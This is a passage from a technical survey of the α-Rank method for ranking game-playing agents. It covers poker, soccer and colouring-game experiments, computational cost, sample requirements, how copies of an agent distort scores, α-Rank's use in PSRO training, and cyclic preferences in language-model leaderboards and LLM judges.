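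Omidshafiei and colleagues also compared α-Rank with the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium throughout AlphaZero's training. Both gave weight only to recent snapshots, and some snapshots lost their weight and later regained it. Nash averaging would give every snapshot in the equilibrium the same score, whereas α-Rank gives them different scores. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since snapshots taken close together are probably almost equal in strength.

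In the soccer game, ten agents with different training methods controlled teams of two in a physics simulator. α-Rank gave six agents positive scores and the other four 0. The top three were the three that the agents' developers had singled out, but α-Rank added three more and revealed many cycles. Nash averaging would also leave out the four that scored 0. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* proves that every agent in a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game belongs to the sink component. The equilibrium may be smaller than the component, as in the four-agent example, where it leaves out D.

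α-Rank has been tested on Kuhn poker with three and four players. The agents came from fictitious play. Agent 0 plays at random, and each later agent, up to agent 3, is an approximate best response to an equal mixture of all the earlier ones. With three players, the profile in which everyone uses agent 3 ranked second. The top seven profiles all give agent 3 to the third player, and the process that α-Rank models spends 74 per cent of its time in them. With four players, the top four profiles give the fourth player agent 1 or 2 instead. Elo's formula predicts results between two players, so it can't describe how an agent's value depends on its seat and on several opponents at once. A Nash equilibrium can, but a game may have several to choose from.

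α-Rank's most surprising result was in Leduc poker, where PSRO had produced three agents for each player. α-Rank gave the whole score to the profile that pairs the players' earliest agents. So neither player can gain by switching alone to a later agent, even though PSRO trains later agents to do well against earlier ones. The training is only approximate, so the later agents may have failed to improve. Players also lose points for illegal moves, so the game is not zero-sum and Nash averaging in its original form does not apply.

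None of the six meta-games has a known correct ranking. In chess, later snapshots mostly ranked higher, which is reassuring, but Elo and Nash averaging would probably rank them higher too. The experiments show that α-Rank produces plausible rankings and detects cycles, but they don't test whether its scores predict anything, such as results against new opponents.

### Partners in a colouring game

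*Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (Koliou and Vouros, 2025) used α-Rank to find which independently trained agents work well together. The agents play a game in which two players colour the ten blocks of a grid, moving simultaneously. Some blocks start hidden, and the game reveals them at random. A player gains 1 point for each neighbouring block of a different colour and loses 2 for each of the same colour. A player also loses 10 points for trying to colour a hidden or finished block, and if both players pick the same block, each loses 1.

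Koliou and Vouros trained 11 agents. Some preferred warm or cool colours, some small or large blocks, and some few or many colours. They simulated 5,000 games for each pairing. At α = 2, the best profile scored 0.42. It paired an agent that likes warm colours and small blocks with one that likes cool colours and large blocks. This makes sense because two such partners rarely want the same colour or block.

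The comparison with Nash equilibria is less convincing. Koliou and Vouros report only two equilibria, which are mirror images of each other, and neither is among α-Rank's top six profiles. They suggest that the strategies in those equilibria do badly with other partners. But in their response graph, no arrow leaves the winning profile, so neither player can gain by switching alone. That makes the profile a Nash equilibrium, so the list of equilibria or the graph must contain an error.

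Noise may be the cause. Averaged over all partners, the first player's best style scored 3.18 and the worst 3.13, so small errors could reverse many arrows. The players also have the same rules and the same choice of styles, so the mirror image of the winning profile should do equally well, but it is missing from the top six.

### The cost of adding players

α-Rank needs a payoff for every profile, and ten players with four agents each form 1,048,576 profiles. Omidshafiei and colleagues describe the method as tractable because its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of profiles. The transition matrix is also mostly zeros, because only one player can switch at a time. With six players and four agents each, more than 99.5 per cent of its entries are zero.

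Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2020), in *α^α-Rank*, object to this way of measuring running time. They compare it to saying that the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is easy because it can be solved in time proportional to the number of routes. The problem is considered hard because that number grows so quickly as cities are added. They argue that the input to α-Rank should be the list of each player's agents, so running time grows exponentially with the number of players. The original team replied that the input is the full payoff table. Yang and colleagues accept that the original team's claim about running time is correct for that input, but point out that someone still has to fill in the table.

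They also conjecture that finding the top profile from the list of agents is NP-hard, but give no proof. Hakim and colleagues cite a proven result on the related problem of finding the sink components. With a full payoff table, this takes time almost proportional to the size of the table. If a short set of rules describes the game instead, the problem can be PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but unlimited time.

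Yang and colleagues estimate that computing α-Rank's transition matrix for 20 players with eight agents each would cost about a trillion dollars. Their own formula and prices give about $72,000 and reach a trillion dollars only at 28 players. They are still right that the matrix is impractical, because 20 players form about 10¹⁸ profiles, each with 141 nonzero entries, which is far too many to store. Their estimate of $207 million for the payoffs of a set of Go programs is based on the cost of training the programs, so it is also misleading for anyone ranking existing agents.

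Yang and colleagues' alternative, α^α-Rank, avoids storing the matrix. It starts with a guess at the share of time spent in each profile, then repeatedly picks a profile at random and adjusts the guess to bring the flow into that profile closer to the flow out. A second version also starts with only a few agents per player. It finds the top profile, adds each player's best response to it, and repeats until no new agents appear. In the worst case it must add every agent, and Yang and colleagues do not prove that it finds the right answer. They run it from several starting points to reduce the risk of a bad result.

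On random matrices with 10,000 rows, α^α-Rank was about 1,000 times faster than a standard implementation of α-Rank and used half the memory. Yang and colleagues then tried two larger applications:

- **Driving.** Five simulated cars each chose among five driving styles, some sensible and some dangerous, which makes 3,125 profiles. Both versions of the method correctly put the profile with five sensible drivers first.
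- **Magnetism.** In the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, each of 25 particles points up or down, which makes about 33 million profiles. The method found the same temperature at which order breaks down as a conventional simulation did.

The second test is impressive for its size, but it avoids two of the main difficulties. A formula gives every payoff, so nobody had to play games to measure the 33 million profiles. The particles' payoffs also form a potential game, in which profitable switches can never form a cycle. The driving test had a single best profile, so neither test shows how well α^α-Rank handles a large game with many cycles.

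### Noisy and missing results

At large α, only the direction of each arrow affects the scores, so a small error matters if it changes which agent appears to win. In the four-agent example, C scores 0.3 and D scores 0.1, and those scores would not change if C beat D only 51 per cent of the time instead of 90. But if C won only 49 per cent of the games in the sample, C and D would swap scores. With a true win rate of 51 per cent, C has a 38 per cent chance of winning fewer than half of 100 games, and still has about a 2 per cent chance of winning fewer than half of 10,000.

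Rowland and colleagues worked out how many games are enough. Suppose there are K players and S profiles, all payoffs lie between −M and M, and every switch changes the switching player's payoff by at least Δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arrow is correct if the number of games per profile exceeds

8M² ln(2SK/δ) / Δ².

Suppose two players have ten agents each, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. If the smallest payoff difference is 0.1, about 6,600 games per profile are enough for a 90 per cent chance that the whole graph is right. If the smallest difference is 0.01, that number is 100 times larger. The number of profiles matters much less, because the games needed per profile grow only with its logarithm.

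With a finite α, the scores change gradually as the payoffs change, but guaranteeing their accuracy takes far too many games to be practical. In one example, two players have two agents each, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, α is 0.1 and the populations are 50. To be 90 per cent sure that every score is within 0.01 of the true value, the formula of Rowland and colleagues requires around 10²² games per profile. In their simulations with soccer and poker data, about 1,000 games per profile were enough for reasonably accurate scores.

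Playing every profile equally often also wastes games on pairings that are already clear. Rowland and colleagues therefore propose ResponseGraphUCB, an adaptive method that keeps a confidence interval for each payoff. It treats the arrow between two profiles as settled once their intervals no longer overlap, plays only the profiles that still have unsettled arrows, and stops when every arrow is settled.

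In the soccer data, each of two players has ten agents, which gives 900 comparisons to settle. The stricter versions of the method used up their budget of 100,000 games before finishing. In some cases, demanding more confidence led to more errors, because the method spent most of its games on a few close comparisons and left many of the others unresolved. With a looser standard, it spread its games more widely and got more arrows right in total.

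If some arrows remain uncertain, one can report a range for each score. Rowland and colleagues show how to find the highest and lowest scores that payoffs within the confidence intervals could produce. They also made a preliminary attempt to estimate missing win rates in two-player games from the results of similar agents.

The adaptive method may never stop if two payoffs are exactly equal, because no number of games will show which is larger. Copies of an agent produce such ties.

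### Copies of an agent

Copies of an agent can change α-Rank's order, as they can change Elo's. Suppose we add A′, a clone of A, to the four-agent example and let α be very large. Each population now has four possible mutants, all equally likely. A and A′ tie, so a single mutant of either takes over a population of the other with probability 1/m, where m is the population size.

Let a be the share of time for A, and b, c and d the shares for B, C and D. A′ also has share a, because it has the same results as A. Takeovers between the two copies cancel out. The other takeovers must balance for each agent, as before:

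- A loses to C and D and takes over from B, so 2a = b.
- B loses to both A and A′ and takes over from C and D, so 2b = c + d.
- C loses to B and takes over from A, A′ and D, so c = 2a + d.
- D loses to B and C and takes over from A and A′, so 2d = 2a.

It follows that b = 2a, c = 3a and d = a. The five shares add up to 8a, so a is 0.125.

| Agent | Score without the clone | Score with the clone | Average stay before | Average stay after |
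|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | 0.40 | 0.25 | 3 mutations | 2 mutations |
| **C** | 0.30 | 0.375 | 3 mutations | 4 mutations |
| **A** | 0.20 | 0.125 (and 0.125 for A′) | 1.5 mutations | 2 mutations |
| **D** | 0.10 | 0.125 | 1.5 mutations | 2 mutations |

(The last column ignores takeovers between A and A′, which are rare in a large population.)

B drops from first to second, although no agent has changed how it plays. Half of all mutants can now replace B, compared with a third before. C still loses only to B, which now makes up a quarter of the possible mutants, so C lasts longer. The effect grows with more copies. With n copies of A, including the original, B's score is 2/(3n + 2) and D's is n/(6n + 4). With five copies, B has 0.118 and D has 0.147, so D outranks B even though B beats D nine times in ten.

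Unlike Nash averaging, α-Rank gives only partial protection against copies. Adding a copy of an agent never changes which of the original agents score above 0, because the copy has the same arrows as its original, but it can change the order of the original agents. Exact copies can be removed, but near-copies are harder to deal with, and saved snapshots of one network are often near-copies. The scores in the chess experiment may therefore depend partly on how often the researchers saved a snapshot.

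### When to stop raising α

Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing, but a researcher who does this can stop too early. In the biased game of rock-paper-scissors described earlier, the order is paper, rock, scissors at both α = 0.1 and α = 1, but all three signs tie in the limit of large α. A researcher who multiplied α by ten at each step might stop at α = 1 and miss the tie.

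In the colouring game, changing α changes the scores a lot even though the winner stays the same. Koliou and Vouros tried values of α from 0.1 to 10 and published the ranking for α = 2, because the lower-placed profiles drop to 0 at larger values. The winning profile scores 0.42 at α = 2 and 1 at α = 10. A reader who saw only the ranking for α = 2 might conclude that several other profiles survive in the long run.

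No single value of α counts as large in every game, because α is always multiplied by a difference in payoffs. Measuring payoffs in cents instead of dollars has the same effect as raising α a hundredfold. For a single population ranked by win rate, researchers can calculate the limit directly instead of searching for a large enough α, as in the four-agent example. With several populations, they should check that both the scores and the order have stopped changing as α increases.

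### Do sink components predict where learning ends?

α-Rank's theoretical justification depends on how well sink components match the attractors of replicator dynamics. In their 2024 paper, Hakim and colleagues asked when the two coincide, and said that a counterexample would be an important advance. Six months later, Biggar and Papadimitriou published the counterexamples described in the previous section, and identified what they have in common.

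In the simplest case of what Biggar and Papadimitriou call a local source, two players are at a profile in the sink component, and each can gain by switching strategy alone. Either switch leads to another profile in the component, but if both players switched, they would reach a fourth profile outside it. α-Rank lets only one population switch at a time, so it never reaches the fourth profile this way. Under replicator dynamics, both players can shift gradually at the same time, which gives the fourth profile a positive probability. They prove that any attractor containing a sink component with a local source must also contain points outside that component.

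They also give a test that guarantees a match in two-player games that pass it. The test covers every two-by-two piece of the game with exactly three profiles in the sink component. For each piece, it starts from the profile diagonally opposite the one outside the component and adds up what each player would gain by being the only one to switch, counting losses as negative. If the sum is never above zero, the component and its mixtures form an attractor. All two-player zero-sum games pass, and so do potential games.

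A three-by-three game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964 is a famous example that passes. Its sink component is a cycle of six profiles, and each switch along the cycle raises the switching player's payoff by 1. At any profile on the cycle, one player would gain 1 by moving forwards and the other would lose 1 by moving back, so these two changes sum to zero. Shapley showed that fictitious play ends up on this cycle instead of at the equilibrium.

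If the gains along such a cycle were unequal, the sum would be positive somewhere and the game would fail the test. The game would still have a matching attractor, because *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* proves that a sink component made up of a single cycle is always stable. The test is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The newer theorem also applies to games with any number of players, and to players who always move towards their current best response.

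The case for sink components is strongest in two-player zero-sum games, where the attractor depends only on the directions of the arrows. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* gives a three-by-three example in which raising one payoff from 3 to 4 changes which strategies the Nash equilibrium uses but doesn't change the arrows or the attractor.

Hakim and colleagues' method, which lets the outcome depend on where the players start, is practical for fairly large games. If the players start at a pure profile, an efficient algorithm computes the exact probabilities of the outcomes. For other starting points, Hakim and colleagues used an ordinary laptop to simulate noisy replicator dynamics on random games with up to 12 players or 12 strategies per player. They repeated the simulations until the estimated distribution was within about 1 per cent of its final value.

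These results concern which profiles survive, but α-Rank's scores also depend on how much time the process spends at each one. Hakim and colleagues say it is an open problem whether the average behaviour inside a sink component matches that of replicator dynamics. α-Rank's own process can differ from replicator dynamics in this respect, as D's score in the four-agent example showed.

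## Can a ranking choose the next training opponents?

A ranking can steer training if its scores set how often the next agent plays each existing one. An agent with a score of 0.4 then appears in 40 per cent of the new agent's games. Such a ranking fits naturally into PSRO, which repeatedly solves the meta-game, trains a new agent against the solution and adds that agent to the population. A meta-solver is the rule that turns the meta-game into a mixture of opponents. Early versions of PSRO used an exact or approximate Nash equilibrium as this mixture.

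*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) used α-Rank's scores instead, in the limit of large α, to run PSRO in games with many players and payoffs that don't sum to zero. In such games, α-Rank only requires solving a system of linear equations, which avoids the difficulties of finding and choosing a Nash equilibrium.

### One training step with the four agents

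Suppose the population consists of the four agents from the earlier example, and PSRO is about to train a fifth. For each mixture of opponents, the table shows how often the new agent would meet each existing agent and how well the existing agents do against that mixture.

| Agent | Share of games (Nash) | Share of games (α-Rank) | Own win rate against the Nash mixture | Own win rate against the α-Rank mixture |
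|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 33% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| **B** | 33% | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| **C** | 33% | 30% | 50% | 46% |
| **D** | 0% | 10% | 37% | 30% |

To improve on the existing agents under the Nash mixture, the new agent has to win more than half its games on average against A, B and C. Its results against D don't count, so it could lose every game to D. That weakness would matter in the next round, because D stays in the population and would have some weight in the new equilibrium.

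Under the α-Rank mixture, the new agent plays all four existing agents, and B most often. B already wins 58 per cent of its games against this mixture, so the new agent has to win more than that. Suppose an agent E could win 55 per cent of its games against each of the four. E would beat every existing agent and would be an improvement against the Nash mixture, but it would do worse than B against the α-Rank mixture. An exact search for the best response would therefore not return E, and might return B, which is already in the population.

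In a symmetric zero-sum game, no existing agent can do better than break even against a Nash mixture. α-Rank's scores are not an equilibrium, so an existing agent can exploit a mixture weighted by them.

### How a best response can miss the sink component

Muller and colleagues built a five-strategy game in which this problem stops PSRO for good. Four of the strategies beat one another in the same pattern as the four agents above, once two of the paper's labels are swapped, but by very different amounts. The fifth, X, beats all of them by a tiny amount. With one choice of numbers that fits the paper's formula, the winners gain:

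| Winner and loser | Winner's gain |
|---|---|
| A over B | 100 |
| B over C, C over D, D over A | 10 |
| C over A, B over D | 1 |
| X over each of the others | 0.1 |

X is the only member of the sink component, so α-Rank would give it the whole score if it were in the population. But PSRO with α-Rank and ordinary best responses never finds it when it starts with A:

1. The best response to A is D, which gains 10.
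2. D beats A, so α-Rank gives D all the weight. The best response to D is C, which gains 10.
3. C beats both A and D, so it gets all the weight. The best response to C is B, which gains 10.
4. The population now has all four strategies, with the α-Rank scores in the first table. Against this mixture, A gains 0.4 × 100 − 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 38.7 on average, and X gains 0.1. The best response is A, which is already in the population, so the process stops.

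(The paper gives slightly different scores in the fourth step, but they lead to the same best response.)

A Nash mixture would lead to X in the fourth step, because X averages 0.1 against it and none of the four strategies averages more than 0. α-Rank fails here because it ignores the size of each win, which the best response depends on. It gives B a large share of the weight although B loses to A by 100, so a learner that maximizes points chooses A instead of X. Muller and colleagues show that the version of α-Rank with a separate population for each player also fails in this game.

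### Beating as many opponents as possible

Their solution is to change the response as well as the mixture. A preference-based best response is the strategy σ that maximises

Σᵢ πᵢ · [σ beats i],

where πᵢ is the α-Rank score of strategy i, and the bracket is 1 if σ beats i and 0 otherwise. It therefore looks for a strategy that beats as much of the α-Rank mass as possible, by any margin. In the fourth step above, A beats only B and scores 0.4. B also scores 0.4, C scores 0.3 and D scores 0.2. X beats all four and scores 1, so the method adds X. Agent E would score 1 as well.

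The sum measures how readily α-Rank's imaginary population would switch to σ if σ were available. A strategy with a high sum is therefore likely to rank well once it is added to the meta-game. With several populations, the method counts the profiles in which a player would gain by switching to σ. It does this separately for each sink component of the current meta-game and can add a new strategy per player for each component.

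Muller and colleagues proved the following for games with finitely many strategies and exact responses. The first row is an older result.

| Type of game | Opponents | Response | What PSRO is certain to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, zero-sum | Nash | Ordinary | A Nash equilibrium |
| Two players, symmetric | α-Rank | Ordinary | No guarantee |
| Two players, symmetric | α-Rank | Preference-based | A cycle within the sink component, or its only member |
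| Separate populations | α-Rank | Preference-based | No guarantee |
| Separate populations | α-Rank | Preference-based, new strategies only | The whole of at least one sink component |

The proof is short for symmetric games without ties. A strategy in the sink component beats every strategy outside it, so it scores 1 against a population that has not yet reached the component. No strategy with a positive share of the mixture can score 1, because it doesn't beat itself. The process therefore can't stop before it reaches the sink component.

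The process may still stop before finding every member. With only A, B and C in the population, each has an α-Rank score of a third and beats exactly one of the others. D beats only A, so all four candidates score a third, and the process may pick one already in the population and stop. If the response has to be new, the process adds D. Training against a Nash mixture with ordinary best responses would also stop at A, B and C, because D wins only 37 per cent of its games against them. D isn't needed for an equilibrium, so whether leaving it out is a failure depends on the goal.

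With separate populations, the preference-based response can get stuck. In the paper's three-player counterexample, reaching the only sink requires one player to first adopt a strategy that looks worse than one already in the population. Requiring new strategies solves this, but it may add many strategies of little use.

The preference-based response is also harder to train. Reinforcement learning normally improves an average reward in small steps, but the number of opponents an agent beats changes only when a win rate crosses 50 per cent. The rule also ranks an agent that wins 51 per cent against all four opponents above one that wins 99 per cent against A, B and C but 49 per cent against D. Muller and colleagues prove that an ordinary best response is also a preference-based one in symmetric two-player games where every pairing has a certain winner, and in transitive games. Most trained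 agents win some games and lose others against the same opponent, so this result doesn't cover them.

### Results on random games, poker and soccer

The clearest test of the new response used random games with two to five players. The largest had five players with 30 strategies each, or 24.3 million profiles. For each size, Muller and colleagues generated a million games and ran each type of response ten times per game from random starting points. They then measured the share of profiles in the final population's sink components that also belonged to sink components of the full game. In most runs, this share was either above 95 per cent or below 5. The preference-based response consistently found more of the α-Rank profiles than the ordinary one. This result supports the theory, but the test measured success by α-Rank's own standard.

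The poker experiments used a different standard, NashConv, which adds up how much each player could gain by switching to a best response. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium. They also used ordinary best responses, so they don't test the preference-based response, and the convergence proofs for it don't apply. The results were:

- In two-player Kuhn poker, α-Rank, an exact Nash solver and projected replicator dynamics approached zero at about the same rate. (Projected replicator dynamics is an approximate solver that keeps every agent's share above a small minimum.) Equal weights were slower.
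- In two-player Leduc poker, α-Rank was competitive with the exact Nash solver.
- In Kuhn poker with three to five players, α-Rank and projected replicator dynamics were about equally fast.
- In three-player Leduc poker, α-Rank was fastest. Equal weights came second for most of training, and projected replicator dynamics eventually reached a similar level.

α-Rank therefore had a clear advantage in only one of these games. It is still notable that it did as well as Nash in two-player poker, since it doesn't aim for an equilibrium.

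In the MuJoCo soccer simulator, Muller and colleagues trained 32 agents at once. Each agent trained half the time through self-play and half against a pool of earlier agents. After every billion learning steps, the three best agents joined the pool. In games of three a side, the best eight agents trained with α-Rank weights on their pool opponents clearly outperformed the best eight trained with equal weights. The paper shows the win rates only in a colour-coded chart, based on 100 games per pairing. The two versions also used different methods to choose which agents joined the pool, so the opponent mixture may not explain the whole difference. Muller and colleagues also compared α-Rank with self-play in games of two a side, and they describe the soccer results as preliminary.

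### Comparisons from 2026

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared meta-solvers on Goofspiel, a card game in which two players bid for prizes. It measured population exploitability, the exploitability of the best possible mixture of the agents in a population. This measure doesn't penalise α-Rank for producing a mixture that isn't an equilibrium. For example, the four agents have the same population exploitability whether they are weighted by α-Rank or by Nash. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) had already argued that such comparisons should evaluate the set of strategies as a whole.

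The table shows the average of four runs with 13 cards. Lower is better.

| Method | After 19 million steps | After 77 million | After 154 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| α-Rank | 0.459 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| Nash | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| Equal weights | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.366 |

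α-Rank improved faster than Nash, but by the end the gap between them was smaller than the variation between runs. Both were far behind Global PSRO, the paper's own method. It trains responses to several different mixtures, estimates how exploitable the population would be after adding each one, and keeps the one that helps most. It also adds a strong response to the population's least exploitable mixture. All the methods had the same budget of game steps, including those that Global PSRO spent on its estimates. In Kuhn poker, which is much smaller, Nash did about as well or slightly better.

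Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on every meta-solver that uses only the results among existing agents, including α-Rank, Nash and equal weights. For any such rule and any number of strategies, there is a symmetric zero-sum game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy. In some of these games, a rule with access to the full payoff table would need only a few steps. The theorem concerns the worst case, but it suggests that there is a limit to how much a better ranking of the existing agents can help.

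α-Rank's main selling point was games with more than two players, and newer solvers now do better there too. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite the code of a meta-solver repeatedly, keeping versions that lowered exploitability. They then simplified the result by hand. The simplified solver works out how each agent would do against the other players' current mixtures and subtracts the average over that player's agents. It adds up these differences over many rounds, and chooses each agent in proportion to its total if that is positive. Both the original and the simplified solver ranked in the top three on all 18 games in the study, four of which had guided the search. On random games with three to five players, they reached lower exploitability than α-Rank, equal weights and two other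 standard solvers. The older solvers usually stopped improving before the halfway point. These experiments used exact best responses in fairly small games, so they don't show how the new solvers would work with trained neural networks.

Another group of methods avoids the payoff table. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, point out that filling in the table can take far more games than training. If each of four players goes from nine agents to ten, there are 10⁴ − 9⁴ = 3,439 new profiles. At 1,000 games per profile, filling them in takes 3.4 million games, while training one new agent takes about 10,000. α-Rank needs the full table, so it requires many games when there are many players, even though its equations are easy to solve. Anytime PSRO instead adjusts the mixture while the new agent trains, giving more weight to opponents that do well against it.

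α-Rank is still a common baseline in 2026, but recent systems that use PSRO for a particular purpose tend to choose other rules. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) names Nash solvers and regret minimisation as the typical choices. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) computes a Nash mixture by linear programming. *PoolFlip* (2025), which trains agents to defend computer systems, gives more weight to the attackers that its defender finds hardest.

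Some researchers also avoid the problem of general payoffs by changing the meta-game. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) trains a learning rule on a game whose payoffs don't sum to zero. But the payoff in its meta-game is the rule's return minus the opponent's, so the meta-game is zero-sum. An ordinary minimax mixture can then supply the opponents for 30 per cent of training.

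### What if successive agents are near copies?

Copies of an agent change α-Rank's scores, so they also change whom the next agent trains against. PSRO can easily produce copies, because a new agent may differ only slightly from the last. The table shows the effect on the four-agent example. Each column gives the combined share of an agent and its copies.

| Population | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
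| α-Rank, no copies | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| α-Rank, five copies of B | 29% | 59% | 7% | 5% |
| α-Rank, five copies of A | 29% | 12% | 44% | 15% |
| Nash, in all three cases | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |

With five copies of B, the new agent would play only 12 per cent of its games against C and D, down from 40. A, the best existing agent against this mixture, would also be harder to improve on because it wins 69 per cent of its games. E, which wins 55 per cent against everyone, would be even further from the best response. The preference-based response would still be E, because E beats the whole population however many copies of each agent it contains.

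Small differences between versions of B affect training much less than the number of versions the researchers keep. Suppose they keep two, and the newer beats the older 51 per cent of the time. α-Rank gives the newer one a 37.5 per cent share and the older one 12.5 per cent. Their combined share is 50 per cent, the same as if they tied. Since the two play almost identically, the new agent's training barely changes.

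Copies occur in practice. When Muller and colleagues ran rectified Nash response on Kuhn poker, one player kept adding the same policy. After three rounds, its population held seven copies, whose measured payoffs against the same opponent varied by chance from 0.484 to 0.518. Comparing what two policies do in every situation reveals copies in Kuhn poker, but is impractical in a game like soccer. The soccer pool consisted of snapshots of the same 32 learners, so it may well have contained near copies, but the experiments did not test whether they affected training.

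Keeping only a fixed number of agents can limit the number of copies. Liu and colleagues do this by removing the weakest agent in the lowest Nash cluster whenever the population is full. In the four-agent example, this rule would remove D. A rule based on average win rates might remove A, since A and D tie for last, and the population would then lose the only agent that beats B. But even under the Nash cluster rule, exact copies of a strong agent could still fill much of the population, because they all belong to the top cluster.

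## Do cycles matter when language models are ranked?

Public leaderboards rank language models by comparing their answers in pairs, so cycles could make these rankings misleading, as they do for game-playing agents. The best known is Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena. A user enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer.

Critics of language model leaderboards make three claims: that judges have cyclic preferences, that the models form cycles in human votes, and that repeated prompts or models bias the scores even without cycles. There is strong evidence that language models acting as judges have cyclic preferences and that repeated prompts bias the scores, but the cycles in human votes are weak. Cycles matter more when developers train a model on preferences between individual answers.

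### From votes to a score

The leaderboard gives each model one score and uses the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies Elo, to turn score differences into win probabilities. Each vote adds a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability of the actual result under the scores, and the fit finds the scores with the smallest total penalty (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026, *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*). Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side and rescales the scores to look like Elo ratings. But the order of the votes doesn't affect the scores, because the fit assumes that the models don't change and weights old and new votes equally (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026, *Leaderboard Hacking*).

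Like Elo, the fit assumes that odds multiply along a chain, so if model A has 2 to 1 odds of beating B, and B has 3 to 1 odds of beating C, then A has 6 to 1 odds of beating C. It also averages over all prompts and voters, so a model that is excellent at coding and poor at poetry can get the same score as one that is average at both.

### Do language models judge in cycles?

Human votes are slow to collect, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two such judges on instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. For each instruction, a judge compared the answers of three models in pairs. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. The table shows how often the three preferences were inconsistent.

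| Gaps in strength between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large, then small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small, then large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Both small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Coin flips would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, so the weaker judge did little better than chance. On over 96 per cent of instructions, it also changed at least one of its three preferences when the order of the two answers was swapped. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where order made no difference, so order effects can't be the only cause of the cycles. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its sensitivity to order but led to more inconsistent preferences.

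When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments of 20 models over all the instructions, they no longer found any cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A.

The ranking still depended on the baseline, the fixed opponent that AlpacaEval compares every model with. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only a fifth of the models kept the same rank throughout. A ranking can depend on the baseline even without a cycle. In the earlier three-player example, player 1 wins 60 per cent of its games against each of the others, and player 2 wins 90 per cent of its games against player 3. Player 1 is the strongest, but player 2 ranks higher if player 3 is the baseline.

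As a remedy, the best-known study of cyclic judges recommends comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results, which gives each model a single score. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent, after a correction for answer length.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) examines whether inconsistent judgments are just noise around a single ranking. Seven open-weight models compared 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people a runaway car might hit. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs in an area many times, with four wordings of the question and the two items in both orders.

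The test uses a condition that holds whenever each item has a fixed score plus independent random noise of the same kind. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the larger of the other two win rates. In nearly every case, the judgments broke this condition by more than sampling noise could explain. The violations persisted when Chawla and colleagues analyzed one wording and one order at a time.

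Results can break the condition without forming a cycle. In the three-player example, player 1 beats player 3 only 60 per cent of the time, which breaks the condition, but the players still have a consistent order. The study also gives an example of a real cycle. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom the car should hit, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

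Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several consistent orders, so its combined judgments form cycles the way majority votes can. A mixture of these orders often predicted new judgments better than a single order did. In several cases, however, the fitted mixture had only one order, as for Gemma 3 12B in three of the four areas, so it can't explain why the judgments failed the test.

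### Do models form cycles in human votes?

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) measured the cyclic part of human votes, starting with 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. Leaving out ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes reduced this to 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The cyclic share was 4.2 per cent. Votes simulated from a Bradley–Terry model, which has no cycles, had an average cyclic share of 2.5 per cent by chance, and only 0.8 per cent of the simulations reached the observed share.

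The cyclic part is therefore probably real but small, compared with 83 per cent in the four-agent example. Its presence doesn't show that any three models beat one another in a circle, because it also appears when model A's advantage over C isn't the sum of A's advantage over B and B's over C. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* adds that combining votes from different people and prompts can create cyclic patterns, and that the platform chose which pairs to show.

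There is also evidence that a leaderboard can have a clear winner even if the models below it have no consistent order. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined some models from an early Chatbot Arena dataset. GPT-4 beat all the others, but the full table of results did not fit a single order.

In the largest test, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used 1.8 million votes on 129 language models from April 2023 to August 2024. It compared Bradley–Terry scores with more flexible statistical models, including one that can represent cycles with four extra numbers per language model. The flexible models reduced the error in predicting new votes by at most 0.02 per cent, and predicted worse than Bradley–Terry scores on pairs of language models that were missing from the data used to fit them.

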